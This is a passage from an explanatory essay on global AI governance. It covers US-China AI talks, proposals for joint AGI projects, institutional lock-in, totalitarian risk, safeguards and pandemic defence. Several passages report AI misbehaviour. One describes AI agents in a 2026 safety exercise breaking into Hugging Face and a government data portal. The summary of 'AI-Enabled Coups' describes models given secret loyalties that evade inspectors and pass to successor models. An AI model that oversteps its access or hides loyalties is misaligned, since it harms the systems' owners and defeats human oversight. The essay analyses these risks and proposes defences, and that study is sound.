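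No written statement from the talks includes this promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.) Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the American government has not explained whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance. Xi and President Biden had already made a narrower promise in 2024 that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

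Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as a significant change for a president who had argued that regulation would help China win. Trump did not say what the guardrails would be or give a timetable. VOA reports him opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

The two governments had promised another round of their dialogue by the end of November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that they had confirmed it for the 27th, whereas EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on the 17th that they had announced no separate date. It is unclear whether officials met on the 27th or what, if anything, they decided, though the leaders did discuss AI in Shenzhen.

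### What would a hotline achieve?

During a safety exercise in 2026, hundreds of AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Another OpenAI agent entered an Australian government data portal. If an American company's agent accidentally got into a Chinese power grid, China might mistake the accident for an attack. A channel for reporting incidents could prevent that dangerous misunderstanding.

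Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably to employ technical staff to handle the notifications. Officials would also have to be willing to answer, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

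The Cold War offers some encouragement. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and agreed on the first limits on their long-range missiles in 1972. But both already had large arsenals by then, and satellites could count missile silos. Binding limits on AI would need much more intrusive verification.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to allow talks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, sees the same lead as an obstacle, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. Both may be right, because a government that feels ahead can talk without much risk, but the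 one behind has little reason to accept limits that would keep it there.

### Pressure from companies and smaller powers

Some of the people building AI want governments to slow them down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in November 2026. He proposed laws requiring independent evaluation and measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, has warned that self-replicating AI worms could appear next year. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that he could hardly imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are.

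The leading companies already have some legal duties. The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a California law of 2025, which Anthropic endorsed, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law limits the pace of development. The White House has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on superintelligence that no court can enforce. The companies promised internal controls and outside audits, and Trump described the arrangement as self-policing, according to the Associated Press. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to a rival, so even an executive who sincerely wants to slow down needs governments to bind everyone else. Executives may also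 favour rules that their companies can afford more easily than newcomers can.

The United Nations has created two bodies on AI, neither of which can inspect a data centre or limit what a developer does. One is a scientific panel of 40 members, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026 over American objections. It assesses evidence about non-military AI but does not prescribe policy. The other, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, brings governments together to talk.

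Britain hopes to achieve more through the G20, a group of major economies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants an accord on AI by the time he hosts its leaders in November 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He cited advice from Britain's AI Security Institute that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though this remains "highly uncertain". His proposed Manchester Compact would include human control, incident reporting by developers and independent assessment of how they manage risks.

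One person familiar with the plan compared it to a "coalition of the willing", according to Politico reporting summarised in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board. A coalition without them could set common standards for AI products sold in its markets but could not stop either country from training a dangerous model at home.

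The strictest AI controls that either power enforces against the other are American export rules on chips, which are meant to keep China behind. On 16 November the US Commerce Department also restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Renting such chips had been expected to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to Institute for Progress estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The rules may strengthen America's bargaining position, but they also encourage China to make its own chips. That would weaken the chokepoint in chip supply that inspectors would need if the two countries ever agreed on limits.

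### Could one state dominate the rest?

Bostrom's alternative, a single dominant superpower, would not require rivals to agree. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that the United States and its allies must reach it before China does. He thinks a comfortable lead would give them time to make the technology safe. From that position of strength, they could then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits.

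During America's four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb, the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war if Stalin refused international control of atomic energy. President Truman's government rejected preventive war, and its early stockpile was too small to guarantee a quick victory.

The American lead in AI seems much shorter. If the nearest Chinese company could catch up in about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated, the United States could spend at most that long on extra precautions before losing its lead. Aschenbrenner's case therefore depends heavily on whether AI that speeds up AI research could turn a small lead into a large one. Even if it could, the leader would have to slow down when its rivals had most reason to hurry.

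In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is not in any state's interest, because it would leave less time for safety research and make nuclear conflict more likely. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. A country with missile submarines at sea, for example, might still be able to destroy the winner's cities unless AI provided a reliable way to find the submarines. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that cooperation, perhaps combined with deterrence, could secure most of the benefits of racing at far less risk.

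Events in 2026 give limited support to their hopes for cooperation, since the two governments have agreed to little more than further talks. But their warning about safety holds even if cooperation fails. A state gains nothing by winning a race to build an AI it can't control. Racing makes more sense if a government is confident it can control the AI and fears that its rival will build it first.

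### Would rivals attack first?

A state that expects a rival to gain permanent control has a reason to attack while it still can. Suppose it rates the harm of being dominated at 100 and the harm it would suffer by attacking, including retaliation, at 20. It thinks the rival's AI project has a 10% chance of bringing dominance and that an attack has a 50% chance of stopping the project. Attacking would then prevent an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5, much less than the 20 it would lose by attacking. If the state's estimate of the rival's chances rises to 60%, an attack would prevent an expected loss of 30 and become worthwhile.

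These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why rivals might not give in. The more convincingly a leading state claims that it is about to win, the stronger its rivals' reason to attack it. Attacking a state that has nuclear weapons is far more dangerous, though. American officials considered striking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. Israel and the United States have since bombed nuclear sites in countries that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

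In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of attack to prevent an AI race. They argue that if a state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that knowing this should deter states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed.

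Sabotage could begin with covert cyberattacks and escalate to bombing data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend building data centres away from cities and making the steps of escalation clear in advance, so that an attack on computers would be less likely to lead to a wider war.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project is only weakly comparable to nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but nobody has agreed on how advanced an AI project must be to justify sabotage. Sabotage would also have to come before the rival succeeded, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack. A government relying on incomplete intelligence might act too late or bomb a data centre that posed no threat.

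Sabotage might also cause only a short delay, because a developer can keep copies of its model elsewhere. In the example above, if an attack had a 10% chance of stopping the project, it would prevent an expected loss of 6 even when the rival had a 60% chance of dominance. A rational state would not accept a loss of 20 to prevent a loss of 6, so the threat would not deter the rival. If deterrence did work, it would keep several powers in place and prevent any of them from becoming a singleton.

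### Could states build advanced AI together?

In a joint project, states would own and govern the same AI instead of racing to build rival ones. The main proposals differ greatly in how many parties would have to agree.

| | Multinational AGI Consortium | Intelsat, under its 1973 rules | Open Global Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Member states | National telecommunications bodies, roughly in proportion to use | Investors from any country |
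| Votes | For member states to settle | By investment, with no more than 40% for one member | Mainly by shareholding, under the host country's law |
| Competing projects | Banned | Allowed after consultation | Allowed |
| Agreement needed first | A global ban on other advanced AI development | A treaty among the founders | Laws in the host country |

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis propose the most centralised version in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023). Their consortium would be the only institution that could develop advanced AI. Members would share the benefits equitably, and companies everywhere could continue to build narrower systems. The paper explicitly leaves aside whether governments could be persuaded to ban everyone else's projects. A consortium would therefore depend on the same verification and enforcement as a treaty, and its members would also have to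 trust whoever ran the laboratory.

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) suggests a more practical precedent. The United States and other countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to build a global system of communications satellites. The United States had most of the technology and began with about 61% of the investment and the votes. Other countries accepted this because the first arrangement was temporary and gave them access to satellites they could not have launched alone.

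Intelsat's members agreed on permanent rules that took effect in 1973 and capped any one member's vote at 40%. If the governors could not agree unanimously, a substantive decision needed either two-thirds of the weighted vote, including at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, whatever their share of the vote. With 40%, the United States could block the first method on its own, since everyone else had only 60%. It needed at least three other governors to block the second. The United States, a leading power, thus gave up outright control but kept a great deal of influence.

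Intelsat succeeded commercially, but the Soviet Union stayed out and helped found a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. Two blocs racing to build superintelligence might not coexist as peacefully as two satellite networks could. An AI project that excluded China could therefore become a larger version of American dominance. A host government could also seize the project's data centres, and the other members' votes would then have very little effect. It would be much more tempted to do this with superintelligence than with satellites.

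The least demanding proposal is Bostrom's, in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). One or more companies would develop AGI under special laws in the host country, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. Bostrom argues that this would be more inclusive than a secret national project and quicker to set up than a new international organisation, because it uses existing companies, stock markets and property law.

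Shared ownership might reduce the danger of a race. In the earlier race model, two teams that know nothing about each other's capabilities have a 75% risk of disaster when capability matters little (μ = 0.5) and enmity is total (*e* = 1). If foreign shareholdings reduced enmity to 0.5, the risk would fall to 50%. But dividends would do little to reassure a Chinese government that feared American military domination, especially if America could freeze China's shares.

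Most of the world's people would also have very little say. If an AI company were worth $1 trillion, a 1% stake would cost $10 billion. Norway's sovereign wealth fund could easily afford that, but the sum is close to Malawi's annual economic output. The model wouldn't stop a state from building its own AI either, so it might spread the benefits of AI without creating a global authority.

### Could an AI become the authority?

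The philosopher Émile Torres argues in *Superintelligence and the Future of Governance* (2018) that human governments may be unable to contain the danger from emerging technologies, which are giving small groups enormous destructive power. States might respond with mass surveillance, but the spread of this power also undermines their ability to enforce the law. Torres concludes that the only plausible solution is a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence, with a new social contract between the AI and the people it governs.

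Torres's solution works only if someone has already solved the alignment problem, and nobody knows how to make a superintelligence reliably friendly. Torres recognises this, and presents the argument as a further reason to prioritise controlling superintelligence. Torres has since become a prominent critic of attempts to build AGI.

Whether the gamble is worthwhile depends on how quickly other dangers are growing. Suppose that a superintelligence built today would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that fifty years of research would reduce this to 5%. If other technologies posed a 0.2% risk of catastrophe in each of those years, the total risk from waiting would be 1 − 0.998^50 × 0.95, or about 14%, so waiting would be safer. If the annual risk were 1%, the total would be about 43%, and it would be safer to build the AI at once. The calculation favours Torres's argument by assuming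 that a friendly superintelligence would remove all later risk.

The evidence for such a high annual risk is weak. In the 2025 laboratory trial, AI did not clearly help novices complete the core tasks in making a virus. Torres also says little about how the superintelligence would gain authority. Somebody would have to build it and choose its goals, so it would probably come from a dominant state, a company or a joint project. An aligned superintelligence might instead advise existing governments and help them defend against attacks, in which case nobody would need to put it in charge.

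### Is a world state inevitable?

The political scientist Alexander Wendt argues in *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003) that a world state will emerge whether or not anyone plans it. He defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He expects two forces to produce it. One is the struggle of people and groups for recognition as equals, because they will fight an order that denies it to them. The other is military technology, which makes war between states steadily more destructive.

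Wendt describes five stages. States first fight without shared rules, then accept each other's sovereignty, then form a world society that also limits violence against individuals. They later agree to defend one another collectively, and finally give a common authority the power to decide when to use force. Each stage before the last is unstable in a way that pushes the world towards the next. States could keep their own cultures, governments and even armies, as long as they could no longer decide alone to go to war.

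Vaughn Shannon replied in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005) that this conflicts with Wendt's own approach to international relations. Constructivists hold that states' interests depend on ideas, which people can change. If so, leaders could choose to keep their states independent. Wendt accepts that their choices affect the speed and path of the process, but he treats reversals as temporary. That makes his theory very hard to test, because he could call any setback a delay.

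History since 1945 is also less favourable to a global authority than the long trend from bands to nation states. The UN has grown from 51 members to 193, largely because empires broke up. International organisations have multiplied too, but most of the new states have guarded their independence closely.

Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of the realist school, warned in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that if world government became a real prospect, states would prepare for a world civil war to control it. Realists expect states to resist any power strong enough to rule them. Waltz's warning applies most strongly to a dominant state or an exclusive AI project, and less to a narrow agreement that leaves each state its army and territory.

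Wendt guessed that a world state might take one or two centuries to form. Even if he is right that one will form, that is far too slow to help with technologies that could become dangerous within decades.

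## What could go wrong under a single global authority?

Waltz warned that states would prepare for a civil war over a world government. Factions would still be tempted to seize it once it was in place. A faction that seizes one country today still faces about 190 others, which can shelter its opponents, refuse to trade with it or go to war. Under a world government there would be no outside countries to do this, so a faction that seized power would have to deal only with its own subjects.

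Such a faction might not need an army. *Stable totalitarianism*, an article by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, points out that totalitarian movements have taken over democracies from within and might do the same to a global institution. The Nazis never won more than 37% of the vote in a free national election, but conservative politicians made Hitler chancellor in 1933 because they expected to control him.

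Rich democracies are harder to capture than poor ones. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997) that no democracy had ever fallen with an income per person above Argentina's in 1975, or about $18,000 in today's money. World output per person is now about $27,000 at purchasing-power parity, so a democratic world government would be above that threshold. But some regions would still be very poor, and Turkey has since become an autocracy at a higher income than Argentina's. About half the world's countries are autocracies by the count that 80,000 Hours cites, and their rulers would presumably want a say in the world government's constitution.

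### Exit and dissent

People harmed by a world government's policies could not escape by moving abroad, as the libertarian Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* points out. About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, when its government built the Berlin Wall to stop the exodus. Another wave of departures in 1989 helped bring down the regime. In *Singleton*, Armstrong asks whether the Eastern bloc would have collapsed if its people had had nowhere to go.

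Fewer than one person in twenty lives outside their country of birth, partly because other countries restrict immigration. A world government that opened its internal borders and let its provinces have different laws could give most people more choice than they have now about which laws they live under. People could leave a badly run province, but moving would not free them from a bad global rule.

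Dissidents would also lose foreign publishers and protection. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn published *The Gulag Archipelago*, his history of the Soviet prison camps, in Paris in 1973 because he could not publish it at home. A reader of a 2005 Econlib post by the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a world despot would at least be unable to justify his powers by pointing to foreign enemies, the way Hitler and Castro did. But Stalin found plenty of enemies at home, and an authority created to stop hidden terrorists would always have an internal enemy to blame.

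### Errors, stagnation and failure everywhere at once

A government's mistakes are easier to notice when it has rivals. In 1948 Stalin backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and Soviet institutes fired the geneticists who disagreed. Geneticists abroad kept working, and by 1965 their results were so plainly superior that Soviet scientists were able to push Lysenko out. If he had controlled biology everywhere, his critics would have had much less evidence against him.

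Separate states can also be slow to correct an error. Japan had largely stopped selling leaded petrol for cars by the early 1980s, but Algerian filling stations sold it until 2021. A world government could have banned it everywhere decades earlier, if it had believed the doctors rather than the manufacturers.

Some economic historians think competition between states encourages invention. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), Joel Mokyr argues that European thinkers benefited from having many rival states, because a thinker whose ideas angered one ruler could move to another's territory. Columbus took his plan to Spain after Portugal's king turned it down. When China's Ming court ended its great ocean voyages in the fifteenth century, there was no rival Chinese court to continue them. Competition may help, but it does not guarantee progress. India was often divided and did not industrialise first,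 while China led the world in technology under the Song dynasty, which ruled most of the country. A global authority would slow some dangerous research on purpose, so the main concern is that it would also stop useful work by mistake.

A single global regulator's errors would affect every country at once. In the late 1950s a West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide, and doctors in dozens of countries prescribed it to pregnant women. It caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 babies. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the drug without better evidence that it was safe. With one regulator for the whole world, the outcome in every country would have depended on whether that regulator employed someone like Kelsey and listened to her.

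Suppose ten regulators each oversee a tenth of the world's population, and each has a 5% chance of approving a harmful product. If their errors are independent, at least one will almost certainly reject it. A single world regulator with the same error rate would expose everyone 5% of the time. The expected number of victims is the same in both cases, but separate regulators nearly always leave some places unharmed, and people there can help the others.

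The comparison reverses for an experiment that could start a pandemic. A single approval would endanger everyone, and the chance of at least one approval is 40% with ten regulators, compared with 5% with one. A global authority therefore makes more sense for dangers that spread than for local ones, which is a good reason not to give it decisions like the one about thalidomide.

### Caplan's totalitarian threat

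Caplan's chapter *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) makes the best-known argument that a world government could become a permanent tyranny. He argues that totalitarian governments want to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of the state, and that because people resist, the rulers threaten harsh punishment and carry it out on a massive scale. Caplan counts more than 100 million civilian deaths under these governments in the twentieth century, and argues that they could have stayed in power with a small fraction of the brutality.

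The main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Germany's enemies destroyed Hitler's regime within thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese live relatively normal lives. Caplan asks whether totalitarian rule is bound to be short-lived or whether the world has been lucky.

He thinks succession is the weak point of totalitarian regimes. A regime can survive for generations only if each new leader believes in it as strongly as the last. But as long as freer and richer countries exist, a totalitarian state has to learn from them or fall behind, so its future leaders find out how much better people live elsewhere. Some of them lose faith and relax the system when they take power.

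Technology could remove this weakness. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists surveillance, behavioural engineering and longer lives for dictators among the advances that concern Caplan, and adds that better lie detectors could help a regime keep doubters out of office. A totalitarian world government would also leave its future leaders with no richer neighbour to envy, and no foreign army could defeat it.

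Caplan recommends protecting individual liberty, publicising the crimes of past totalitarian regimes, and opposing the merger of states into larger unions. He fears that exaggerated warnings of doom will become the excuse for a world government. At Econlib (2008), he quotes his own chapter's advice that people who want countries to unite against threats to humanity should consider whether "unification itself is the greater threat".

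Caplan bases this argument on very few cases, and North Korea doesn't fit them well. Power there has passed from father to son twice, in 1994 and 2011, and the regime has not loosened its control much, even though South Korea, a rich democracy, is just across the border. It has kept control partly by keeping foreign news out, as Caplan would expect. But if a regime can do that beside such a neighbor, totalitarianism may be able to last without a world government.

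His recommendation also depends on his view of the other dangers. He says nuclear war is the only threat in the book containing his chapter that makes him hesitate. Someone who thinks an engineered pandemic is likely could accept everything he says about succession and still want stronger global institutions. 80,000 Hours takes a middle position, accepting some increase in global cooperation but saying it is unsure how to weigh this against the risk of tyranny.

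### Could AI make an institution permanent?

Every government so far has relied on people, who age, forget things and can be disloyal. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could change this. Lock-in means a state of affairs that becomes extremely hard to reverse. They conclude that an institution run by AGI could competently pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

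Computers can preserve information almost perfectly by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. Suppose each copy of an institution's goals has a 1% chance of being corrupted in a year, independently of the others, and the institution repairs its copies annually. With three copies, the chance that most of them are corrupted in the same year is about 0.03%. With nine, it is about one in 80 million, which adds up to roughly 1% over a million years.

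The meaning of a text can change even if its wording stays the same. American judges, for example, have reinterpreted the same constitutional clauses many times. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could address this by preserving the minds that interpret its goals as well as the goals themselves. It could store an AI that understood what its founders wanted, consult that AI about new situations, and restore an earlier version if the current one began to drift. AI systems could also do the work of soldiers and officials, so the institution would not depend on people who might rebel.

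The argument holds only if somebody builds AGI and makes it reliably pursue the intended goals, which nobody yet knows how to do. The institution must also be strong enough to defeat any challenger. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider a case in which most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create such an institution, and a world government would satisfy that condition from the start. They claim only that lock-in would be feasible. Copying would not protect against a flaw in the original goals, since every copy would contain it.

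Holden Karnofsky's essays on the importance of this century rely on the possibility of lock-in, but in *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, he called his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". He had little to cite except informal notes by Riedel. The later report is much more thorough, though its argument is still about machines that do not exist.

The goals need not be evil, since the same methods could preserve a bill of rights or a rule that the institution must dissolve itself after fifty years. But people who locked in a liberal constitution would also lock in whatever they had misunderstood. If eighteenth-century governments had been able to do this, many would have made slavery permanent.

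### How do autocracies end?

Armstrong was more optimistic. He concluded in *Singleton*, from the examples he knew, that dictatorships are not very stable and that severe turns for the worse become unlikely after the first few generations of leaders. He admitted that this picture was informal and asked for systematic research.

For *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), the political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz identified 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They defined a regime by the group that chooses the leaders and sets policy, so Iran under the shah and Iran under the clerics count as two regimes. For each regime that ended, they recorded how it lost power, how violent the change was and what replaced it.

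Their data support Armstrong in one respect. Regimes led by a dominant party lasted about 26 years on average, compared with about 11 for personal dictatorships and 7 for military ones. But about half of the regime changes replaced one autocracy with another, so a country may remain under dictatorship for generations even if each particular dictatorship is fragile.

The death of a dictator usually changes less than Caplan's account might suggest. Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. Caplan could reply that he only said regimes often become less totalitarian when leaders die, not that they end. We can't test that claim with data on regime survival, because the Soviet Union counts as the same regime under Stalin and Gorbachev.

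These averages are a poor guide to how long a world government would last. All 280 regimes had foreign neighbours, mortal leaders and human soldiers, and nobody knows how much of the annual risk of ending came from those. If a regime had a constant one in 26 chance of ending each year, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be about one in a hundred quadrillion. If the annual chance fell to one in a thousand, it would be 37%. Armstrong suggests studying isolated societies such as Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for more than 250 years and kept foreign contact to a minimum for most of that time. This is one case, from before the telegraph, but it gives some reason to worry that a regime without foreign rivals would last longer.

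### Does AI surveillance prevent protest?

Armstrong's other reason for optimism was that surveillance had done little harm in Britain, a democracy with ordinary cameras. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, examines a harder case, facial recognition in China.

One study compared reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of world news, with nearly 3 million government contracts. After unrest in an area, the local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology and high-resolution cameras. Companies that won these contracts then developed more new software, both for commercial customers and for the police.

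Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether facial-recognition cameras reduced unrest. A simple comparison of areas with many cameras and areas with few would have been misleading, because officials bought cameras where they expected trouble. Weather also affects how likely people are to protest, but officials can't control it. Good protest weather led to less unrest in areas where officials had already bought a lot of facial-recognition technology than in areas where they had not.

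This is better evidence than Armstrong's recollection and supports the opposite conclusion, but it has limits. Areas that buy more cameras may also hire more police or censor more news, although Beraja and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations. News reports miss many small protests. The study also measured unrest, and a government can suppress much unrest without becoming permanent. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against the government's COVID-19 restrictions despite the cameras, and within weeks the government abandoned most of the rules. The police later traced some of the protesters, so surveillance may help governments more to punish protest than to prevent it.

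### AI-enabled coups

A dictator needs other people to carry out orders, and they sometimes refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed within three days, partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some officers held back from dragging legislators out, and the legislators inside voted within hours to end martial law.

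*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection. A head of government might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A developer might give a system a secret loyalty that inspectors fail to notice, and the system might pass that loyalty on to models it helps build. A small group with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to plan a coup, design weapons or break into military networks.

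No one has yet carried out such a coup, so the argument is a forecast. A coup of this kind would also require AI that can replace most of an army and reliably do what the plotters want. But a global authority could make one easier by deliberately restricting who has access to advanced AI. *Taking control*, for example, proposes an international AI monopoly, which would have exclusive access by law. The MIRI draft carries less of this risk because it would forbid the two leading powers from building such systems too.

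Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, testing it for secret loyalties and giving several bodies access to the most capable systems. They also suggest that armed forces buy AI from more than one developer, so that a single hidden loyalty could not affect all their systems. A world government could adopt these rules, but its leaders would have the most to gain from quietly removing them.

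### Would constitutional safeguards hold?

Armstrong deliberately left safeguards out of his proposed research. He argued that it is easy to show a transparent world government would be better than a secretive one, but that this affects the decision only if the transparent one would be worth its risks and the secretive one would not. Safeguards are also unusually difficult to design for a global authority, because one strong enough to stop it from abusing its power might also stop it from using that power properly.

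**A limited mandate.** Restricting the authority to weapons of mass destruction and AI that might kill on a similar scale would not limit what it can see. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which made it easier for police to search a home and tell the owner later. Of about 11,000 requests in 2013, only 51 concerned terrorism, and most concerned drugs. The act did not confine the power to terrorism, a mistake that careful founders of a global authority would avoid. But an official watching everyone through Bostrom's freedom tags would still see political meetings as well as laboratories.

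An authority's mandate is easier to keep narrow when its monitoring equipment can't be used for anything else. An inspector who counts AI chips in a data centre doesn't learn how people vote, and a screening service that receives only DNA sequences can't read anyone's messages. A limited mandate could therefore work reasonably well for large AI training runs and DNA suppliers. It would offer much less protection if the authority had to search for small groups working in private.

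Federalists answer Kant's warning about a universal monarchy by pointing out that a world government can leave most laws to its provinces. James Madison went further in *Federalist No. 10* (1787), arguing that a large republic is safer than a small one because it contains so many interests that no single faction can easily form a majority.

If a faction needs to win a majority of provinces and has an independent 30% chance of winning each one, its chance of success is 16% with five provinces and 5% with fifteen. India is a very large and varied federation, yet in 1975 its prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared an emergency, jailed tens of thousands of opponents and later dismissed two opposition-run state governments. Voters removed her in 1977, in an election she had chosen to call.

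Provinces that kept their own armed forces could resist a tyrant more effectively, but they could also keep out inspectors looking for a pathogen. In 1957 President Eisenhower sent soldiers to Little Rock, Arkansas, to make the state admit black pupils to a white school. Few people now object to how he used that power, but a worse president could have misused it.

The authority could require several independent bodies to approve any use of force. Suppose each body has a 95% chance of approving a justified action in time and a 10% chance of approving an unjustified one.

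| Approval needed | Chance that a justified action goes ahead | Chance that an unjustified action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 95% | 10% |
| All of three bodies | 86% | 0.1% |
| Two of three bodies | 99% | 3% |
| Three of five bodies | 99.9% | 0.9% |

Majority rules do better than a single body in both columns, so this safeguard need not weaken enforcement. But the figures hold only if the bodies are independent, and if one party appoints all five, they may act as a single body. Requiring approval also does little if a commander can act without it, and whoever controls the software of an AI army might be able to.

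For that reason, the consultants behind the Baruch Plan wanted to divide the plants among many countries. Daniel Deudney defends a broader version of this approach in *Bounding Power* (2007), proposing that states restrain one another, particularly over nuclear weapons, without a world state above them. His arrangement would survive the capture of any one member, but only because it is not a singleton. It would also leave members the means to fight each other.

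**Independent courts** can rule against an authority but have no troops to make it obey. President Yoon Suk Yeol left office when South Korea's Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, but by then the legislature had impeached him and the army had not supported him. A government can also pack a court, as Hugo Chávez's allies did in 2004 when they expanded Venezuela's supreme court from 20 judges to 32 and chose the new ones.

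Secrecy makes a judge's work harder. An authority searching for pathogen designs could not publish its evidence without spreading the designs, so its judges would often hear only one side. The American court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents also often hears only one side. Between 1979 and 2012 it approved about 34,000 requests and refused 11. Officials sometimes changed or withdrew weak requests before a decision, so the figures exaggerate the court's leniency, but they are not evidence of strict review. Lawyers with security clearance could argue the other side without hindering enforcement much.

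The founders could make the authority's powers lapse unless member states renewed them. Rome used a version of this for about three centuries, appointing dictators in emergencies for no more than six months. The limit stopped working when commanders had armies loyal to them personally. Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

The law that let Hitler govern without parliament also had an expiry date, 1 April 1937. By then his party was the only legal one. Its deputies renewed the law that year and again in 1939, and Hitler extended it himself in 1943.

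An honest government would have a different problem, because the danger might remain when its powers expired. If people could still make a pandemic pathogen at home when inspectors were due to leave, members would have good reason to keep renewing the powers. Expiry dates are more practical for particular measures, such as a chip limit that better safety research might make unnecessary. Even then, members could enforce the date only if they still had enough independent power to refuse a renewal.

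## What do defence and decentralised governance cost?

Dividing power among many states makes a permanent world tyranny less likely, but it also means that nobody can impose one rule on every laboratory and data centre. Some attacks and accidents will happen that a competent global authority might have prevented. A pluralist world, in which several independent centres of power persist and can refuse one another, can limit the damage from these events. Overlapping institutions and rivalry between AI developers are further drawbacks.

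### How would defence against a pandemic work?

Police have to identify a plotter before an attack to prevent it, whereas a vaccine or an air filter works the same way whether a virus came from a bat, a government laboratory or a terrorist.

Defence starts with noticing the outbreak. Doctors usually test for diseases they already suspect, so they can miss a new one. Sequencing machines can read all the genetic material in a sample from a patient with an unexplained fever, or from a city's sewage. Software can pick out sequences that resemble a known pathogen or become more common each week. If infections double every three days, officials who notice an outbreak three weeks earlier face 1/128 as many cases. The Biden administration's *American Pandemic Preparedness* (2021) includes both sequencing in clinics and sewage monitoring.

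Respirators, which are close-fitting masks that filter out nearly all airborne particles, can protect people before anyone has identified the pathogen. So can ventilation, air filters and germicidal lamps. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others, respirators halve transmission, and cleaner air cuts the remaining transmission by 40%. Each person then infects 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. If both measures were half as effective, each person would infect 3 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 1.8 others on average, and the outbreak would keep growing.

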